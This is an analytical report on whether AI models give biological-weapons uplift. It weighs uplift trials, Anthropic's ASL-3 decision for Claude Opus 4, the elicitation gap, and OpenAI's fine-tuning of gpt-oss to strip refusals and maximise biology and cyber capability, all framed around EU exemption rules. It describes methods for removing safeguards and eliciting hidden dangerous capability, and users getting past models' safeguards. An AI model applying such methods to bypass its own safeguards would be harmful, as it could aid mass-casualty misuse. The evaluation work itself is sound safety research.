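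Learning the result lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters did regard this kind of trial as informative, since the median rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. These are opinions about a very uncertain risk, but they suggest that a regulator should change its estimate only modestly after a null result from one trial.

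### Why the trial may understate what models can do

About 94% of participants failed regardless of the help they had, so the final outcome can hide real progress. The model group was further along in most steps when time ran out, and a determined attacker could continue for longer than eight weeks. But the trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the short deadline.

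The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Righetti notes that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that users may take months to learn what a new model can do. However, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. That comparison is too imprecise to be conclusive, and it doesn't test whether using the models more skillfully would have helped.

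The models caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on one core task, which began with choosing materials, a step participants could do at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who got that far had requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the practical part, and 12 of them did.

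The success rate for the practical part was therefore 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. If the other 31 people had also made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 model users would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows that poor laboratory skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models often gave wrong advice in 2025, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

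This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use the trial now. A shortage of practical skill might persist through several generations of models, but developers can correct bad advice within a year. Other work shows signs of such progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot on a software task in which people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. A software task is a poor guide to laboratory work, but the comparison shows how quickly a result about older models can go out of date.

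### Novices or trained people?

Some critics object that the trial should have studied people with scientific training rather than novices. Trained people can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and do the practical work, so they would probably benefit from a better model before novices do. A regulator who waits for novices to succeed would then learn of the danger late. Past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army biodefence scientist.

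*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes a milder version of the argument, suggesting that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. The trial provides little evidence either way. Participants with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more from the models, but nearly all the participants were beginners.

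The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 200 million adults without relevant training and one million with it, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass deaths. Then 200 untrained people and one trained person want to do so. A model would add 0.2 expected attacks if it raised the trained person's chance of success by 20 percentage points, or if it raised each untrained person's chance by 0.1 points. Ruling out an increase as small as 0.1 points would take about a million participants in each arm of the trial, by the formula above.

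Given these numbers, it is not safe to study only novices, and a null result among them can hide an effect that matters. Trials with trained people would be better for finding large effects, but they are harder to run. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Righetti still wants researchers to start piloting trials with trained people now.

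### What a provider could do with the result in 2026

A provider asking the European Commission to exempt a model released in late 2026 could not use the trial to show that its model is far behind the leading ones, because the trial compared models with the internet, not with one another. The trial could help only a provider who argues that its model poses no systemic risk for some other reason, and it would support that argument for only one part of one kind of harm.

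The trial would support a limited claim about a weak model. Participants could choose among all the leading models of mid-2025, and a single weaker model is unlikely to be more useful than that selection. If thorough tests without safeguards show that the provider's model is clearly worse at biology than o3 and Gemini 2.5, the trial is good evidence that the model would not triple a novice's chance of success. The trial would not rule out a smaller increase. Since the provider bears the burden of proof, the exploratory finding that the models probably helped a little would count against the provider's claim.

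The trial would not support an exemption for one of the leading models of 2026. It also does not cover trained users, specialised biology tools built on top of a model, or any harm outside biology. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk. No trial can test even the narrow claim that a model gives untrained people "no material help" with a biological attack until "material" is defined as a number.

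A provider could pay for a trial of its own model, with a margin that the Commission accepts in advance. At a margin of 5 points, the trial would need about 840 people. Righetti puts the cost of the 153-person Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. Several providers could therefore share one internet group and split the cost.

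Time is the bigger obstacle. The trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A provider would have to carry out its extra duties throughout such a trial, and might have replaced the model by the end. Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict practical help, with developers relying on the benchmarks in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds uplift. Developers can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so a trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release.

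## Uplift studies with other results, and a developer that could not rule the risk out

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every model, so most evidence on biological uplift comes from studies in which people write plans or answer questions at a computer. Two such studies from early 2024 found no significant benefit from AI models, while one from 2026 found a large benefit. Between those dates, Anthropic had to decide how to release a new model when its own tests gave mixed results.

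### Two null results from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. RAND randomly assigned four teams to use only the internet and eight to use the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

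Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With only 12 plans, the exercise could have missed a sizeable effect. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. The models also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about what the models could do without safeguards, which is what matters for a European exemption.

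A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. RAND added three teams, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the highest score of any team. Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of that team's plan to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The graders also scored that plan without the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND ran no internet-only teams with the same backgrounds, so these scores don't measure uplift.

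A larger trial followed within days. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half at student level. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

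GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance results by dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

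In a safety test, such a correction favours the developer because it makes a real effect harder to establish. OpenAI made a similar point, that missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. The most natural reading of the trial is that GPT-4 probably helped experts a little with written tasks, and that nobody knew whether this much help mattered.

Both results soon circulated in a simpler form. Two forum posts about bioterrorism attacks had titles beginning *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. OpenAI's own summary was that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that RAND and OpenAI had both probably overstated their results, because RAND tested only planning and OpenAI tested only the ability to find information. Walsh also criticised OpenAI's scoring,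 which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for correct later ones. This could have hidden some of the model's help.

Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. That distance matters a great deal when applying a null result to the next model.

### Novices who did much better with models

By 2025 the models had improved considerably. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without access to AI models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access could use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

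Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, which is about 0.05 without models and 0.21 with them. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

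Model users did better than the internet group on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, they scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. For that task, Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. The experts could use the internet but not AI. They had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison doesn't show that a model makes a novice as capable as an expert.

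On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with its help. On one molecular biology test, it scored 49% alone, while novices who could consult it and other models scored 25%. A person who used the models more skilfully or trusted them more would probably have gained more.

The study also has weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants found test questions posted online, though Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers. The gaps are too wide for these problems to account for, but ten people is a small sample for an exact figure.

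The study's claim about safeguards calls for more caution. According to its abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The main text states only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Some of them may never have asked a question that a model would refuse.

### Why the studies disagree

Two further studies help to distinguish between the possible explanations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of this kind of laboratory work. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed a common three-day procedure at the first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the ChatGPT group and three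 in the internet group had completed it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, asked people with little or no education in these subjects to write attack plans. Some had a model from the start, some never had one, and some wrote a plan alone and revised it with a model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

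The table compares these studies with Active Site's laboratory trial and with a planning trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.

| Study | Participants | What they had to produce | Models | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of researchers | Attack plans | Two unnamed models from 2023 | On | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | GPT-4 | Off for biologists, on for students | Small gains, not significant after correction |
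| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | Laboratory work | ChatGPT o1 | Not stated | Too few people to tell |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Weapon acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 | Off | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Laboratory work | Leading models of mid-2025 | Separate filters off | No significant difference in main outcome |
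| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Test answers and code | Leading models of mid-2025 | On | Large, significant gain |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited training | Attack plans | Unreleased model | Not stated | Uplift confirmed in one of four areas |

Better models plausibly explain why the computer-based studies of 2025 found more uplift than those of 2024. They can't explain the gap between Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's trial, because both compared novices using much the same models with novices using only the internet. The obvious difference is the kind of work. A model can answer a written question, but it can't handle a pipette or notice that a sample looks wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

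Participants' opinions in Active Site's trial fit this explanation. Over the eight weeks, participants who could use models came to see them as less helpful, while those who couldn't grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Expressed as an odds ratio, Active Site's main result has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps Zhang and colleagues' interval of 2.6 to 6.9. Because so few people completed the laboratory tasks, the trial could not rule out an effect at the low end of the computer-based study's interval.

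A task's difficulty can also hide an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy, since most of the internet group eventually managed it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's tasks met that condition, but almost nobody could complete them with AI either. A good test has to be hard enough that the internet group struggles but easy enough that a useful model makes a visible difference, and researchers can find that level only by running pilots.

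The effect of expertise is harder to determine. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but they also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests, so the difference may have come from their training or from the safeguards. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. If lack of it is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a model that only improves written answers adds little risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published almost two years after its own null result, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle. They questioned three models from 2024 about a dangerous laboratory process and judged the guidance accurate.

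One of the three models was Llama 3.1 405B, which otherwise looks like a promising candidate for an exemption. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues had no comparison group and no novices doing the work, so they don't measure uplift. But they would make it harder for Meta to claim that the model offers no material help.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) accept that laboratory skill and access to equipment are real obstacles that developers' tests mostly miss, but they doubt that hands-on skill matters as much as the sceptics think. They consider a poor score on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find a high score ambiguous.

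This asymmetry is useful to a provider with a weak model. If the model doesn't help people with written tasks, it is unlikely to help them much in a laboratory, so a well-run computer-based study could support an exemption at far lower cost than a laboratory trial. A provider whose model does help with written tasks would need to show that the help makes no practical difference, and the existing laboratory studies are too small to do that.

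### Why Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had a model with ambiguous results. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, ties protections to capability thresholds. A model reaches one of these thresholds, and needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. All of Anthropic's earlier models had the weaker ASL-2 protections.

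In the planning trial, participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% with only the internet, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

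Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The internet group averaged 25%, so the lower limit corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored below that, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the limit to rule the risk out.

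This was sensible because the result was sensitive to small changes in the data. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9 times. One participant with an unusually poor plan could make that difference in a group of eight to ten people.

The other tests gave mixed results. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its limit. On two long automated tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as grounds for ruling the risk out and those above 80% as grounds for ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

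Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 protections if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and that it might remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The protections included classifiers that block a narrow range of CBRN requests, monitoring for people who bypass the classifiers, and over 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could adopt them as a precaution because they affected few ordinary users.

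Therefore, neither the decision nor the uplift of 2.53 establishes whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Like the European presumption, Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but unlike a European provider, Anthropic wrote the rule, chose the limits and judged the evidence itself.

The company also chose a more demanding baseline than European law does, measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023 rather than against the most advanced models.

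### ChatGPT agent and the models of 2026

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

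Anthropic's later tests focused more on higher levels of danger. Its report on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, includes a virology uplift trial for ASL-4, the next threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it defined that threshold as substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it considered Opus 4 far below it.

*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives results from another virology trial. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail, but participants made about a third fewer with the newer model. Mythos Preview alone scored 57% on the troubleshooting test on which experts average 22%.

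OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* commits the company to improving safeguards as capabilities grow and to giving vetted defenders wider access to its models. Such measures may make a capable model acceptable to release, but they can't support a European exemption. A provider that has applied extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out biological misuse would find it very hard to win an exemption by arguing that its model is harmless, since its own report would be evidence against that claim.

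This gives companies a reason not to run trials, because a company that runs a careful trial and reports an uncertain result weakens its own case, while one that runs no trial has no result to explain. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. The comparison evidently left out older work, because OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial in 2024 and, according to Ho and Berg, Meta had run one for Llama 3. A regulator can weaken this incentive by treating the absence of a trial as a gap in the provider's evidence, which the burden of proof already allows.

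### Can outsiders check the reasoning?

Even a developer that publishes its trials may not explain how the results support its decision. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight developers' biological risk tests and found that most of the tests not based on public benchmarks were described in too little detail for a reader to know what they measured. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run any biological risk tests. Anthropic described the most tests, including ten for Opus 4, but Ho and Berg concluded that readers still had to take the results largely on trust.

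Their main example is the Opus 4 planning trial. Anthropic didn't publish the grading rubric or explain where its limits of 2.8 and 5 times came from. Five times the internet group's 25% is 125%, which no plan could reach if the maximum score was 100%. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, the model group would have needed 105%. On this reading, no model could have reached either limit for significant risk. The report doesn't state the range of possible scores, so there may be a better explanation.

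Anthropic also doesn't define the ± figures where it reports the trial's average scores, and their meaning affects the conclusion about Sonnet 4. The averages were 25% ± 13% for the internet group, 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, then with nine people per group the 95% interval for the uplift would be roughly 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4's interval would cross the limit of 2.8, which fits Anthropic's decision to apply the stricter protections to that model alone.

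But if the ± figures are 95% margins of error for the averages, Sonnet 4's interval extends to about 3.0, and the trial didn't rule the risk out for that model either. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable, including Deloitte's assessment that it was clearly below Opus 4. But Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long automated tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. And the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one.

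Ho and Berg still considered Anthropic largely justified in applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. They didn't think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they agreed that nobody could rule it out. Weak evidence can justify taking a precaution more easily than omitting one, so the decision to leave Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections needed better support than the decision about Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 decision is also the one that resembles a request for an exemption.

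Developers can reasonably defend some of the secrecy. Anthropic withholds certain limits and results because they are sensitive, and shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test its models before release. An attacker could learn from a detailed rubric which steps matter most. Ho and Berg partly accept this defence, but point out that the range of possible scores, for example, would be of little use to an attacker.

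The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that applied STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found no model report that met all its criteria. They propose that, before a study starts, developers set the type of participant, the kinds of attack, the baseline and the rule for deciding what counts as material uplift. But setting that rule in advance doesn't show that it is a good one.

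A provider has less excuse for secrecy in an exemption procedure than in a public report, because it can give the European Commission the rubric, individual scores and reasons for its limits in confidence, and the Commission can have its own experts check them. If the provider still withholds them, the Commission has good reason to find its arguments insufficiently substantiated.

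## Results that change when a model is tested harder

A test result describes the model only as the evaluators set it up, even if the developer discloses everything about the test. The same model may do much better with clearer instructions, better tools, more time to compute or further training. This difference, called the elicitation gap, matters most to a provider seeking an exemption, which has to show what its model can't do.

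### How a model that fails can later pass

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an idea of how large the gap can be. It covers two language models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Users can choose how long the models reason before answering and whether they have tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The larger model's scores were:

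| Benchmark | Short reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| GPQA-diamond (expert science questions) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

All three columns show results for the same model. If a regulator had set a limit of 10% on the last benchmark, the model would have scored half the limit in one setting and almost double it in another. Tools added about five points in mathematics but less than one on the science questions, so the gain on one test is a poor guide to the gain on another.

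Prompts and agent software (the program that lets a model take actions) can hide a model's ability too. When METR (2024) compared agents built on the same version of GPT-4, two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one. Training had the largest effect. GPT-4's success rate on METR's 195 tasks rose from about 5% to about 30% after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools. METR then improved the prompts, tools and ways of choosing between actions, and the rate rose to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

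In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the gains from improving a model after its initial training in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C gets a new tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to do equally well, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, would match one trained with 4 × 10^25, at least on the tasks the technique helps with. The figures are rough, because they come from other papers, whose writers had an interest in choosing benchmarks that made their own techniques look good.

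These estimates are now out of date. METR had tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and this training produced a kind of gain that METR's techniques had not covered. More recent results vary too much to support a single new estimate. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit, whereas OpenAI found in 2025 that several extra techniques barely improved gpt-oss.

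### Training a model to do its worst

OpenAI obtained that result by modifying gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, as an attacker might. A developer can't add safeguards to a downloaded copy or take it back, so OpenAI would have learned little about misuse from testing only the released version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the model not to refuse requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

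OpenAI compared these versions with its own o3, a closed model that it had judged below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology it also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The retrained biology version improved greatly on some tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. An evaluator who saw only the first score could have mistaken refusal for inability. The retrained version remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

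In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the score on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried other techniques, which added at most four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

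OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the High level. It accepted that the release might add slightly, but not significantly, to what open models could do in biology, and it released the model.

A provider that seeks an exemption on the grounds that it kept dangerous material out of the training data would have to measure the effect of its filtering rather than assume it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and also roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that reduction. This doesn't show that filtering is useless, because halving a dataset is a much weaker step than removing it.

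### Was gpt-oss above the threshold?

The model was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. According to OpenAI, the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7.6 × 10^9 seconds. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, and twice that in an 8-bit format. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit or 6 × 10^24 in 8-bit. To reach 10^25, the chips would have had to run at 66% of peak in 8-bit, which would be unusually efficient. The total would be somewhat higher if the published hours leave out some of the later training.

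Because gpt-oss is probably below the European threshold, it is not an example of a harmless model that the threshold covers. It came close to o3 in biology, which suggests, if anything, that the threshold misses some models worth examining. The study is useful here because a provider above the threshold could copy its method.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. SecureBio also tested the retrained model, but OpenAI mostly asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because the training was expensive.

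METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and was satisfied with the response to five of the six it considered most urgent. For example, OpenAI had repaired a test that overestimated performance. The sixth was to explain what result would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not tell METR what they were or how it had set them. Outsiders could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tested the model, but not whether the results were low enough.

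The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and it removed one passage about an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Better evidence, but still relative

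The study is much stronger evidence than an ordinary test that finds no dangerous capability, where a low score may mean only that the model refused or that nobody tried very hard. OpenAI removed the refusals, trained the model for the dangerous field and reported the effect of further effort. When further effort stops producing gains, as it did in cybersecurity, it is more plausible that the evaluators were near the model's limit.

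How close a test comes to measuring a model's full capability depends on the testers' skill. OpenAI's researchers are probably better at training models than almost any attacker. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were basic, and that restoring the biology documents they had filtered out might have produced further gains. In the cyber tests, many failures occurred because the model managed its time badly or gave up too soon on a promising approach, which had little to do with cybersecurity. Better agent software might correct such faults even if the model learned nothing new about computer security.

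The choice of comparison models mattered just as much. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI judged them good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models. Before those releases, the same scores would have looked more like an advance. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, however, so they could probably do better than they did in the tests, and the study may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

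METR describes o3 as close to the High level because it had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. A model that does slightly worse than o3 therefore has little room to improve before it reaches that level.

It is also unclear how much later training should count against the original model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do what it already could from training that gives it new abilities. Wallace and colleagues report that the biology version gained in both ways. Either kind of gain can cause harm, but a regulator has to limit how much training it counts, since almost any model could become dangerous with enough of it. OpenAI set its limit at an attacker with a budget in the millions. It left out, for example, a biology company that retrains the model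 extensively and then publishes the result. The European rule that a company becomes a provider after using about a third of the original compute suggests another limit, with the original provider responsible for anything smaller.

### Old models in new papers

A provider could also cite published research in which AI models did badly at some task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how well such research describes current models. The study started with 112,303 search results dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Using a language model for most of the reading, it identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

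Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each tested model was behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The 10.45-point figure is uncertain because most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but a regulator should not rely on the larger number alone.

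The figures on missing information are more troubling:

- Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the tests.
- Of the full papers on models that can reason at length, 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. Only 2.2% of abstracts did.
- An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, not about the models tested.

The gpt-oss scores show that changing the reasoning setting alone can nearly double a result. Small losses from different aspects of a test also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects each bring out 95% of what the model could do, and act independently, the whole test brings out 63% of it.

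The audit did not cover dangerous-capability evaluations, and it did not repeat any tests to see whether the conclusions would change. Still, a regulator should not accept a paper's general statement that "AI" cannot do something as evidence about a current model. The regulator needs the model's exact version, the date, the reasoning setting, the tools and the prompts, and should give the result little weight if they are missing. If a provider wants an exemption for a model from 2024, a 2024 study of that model is still relevant, provided the test was thorough and the provider allows for later improvements in tools and training.

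### Leaving room for later gains

Some experts doubt that any test is thorough enough. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It adds that developers and users often discover unexpected abilities only after release.

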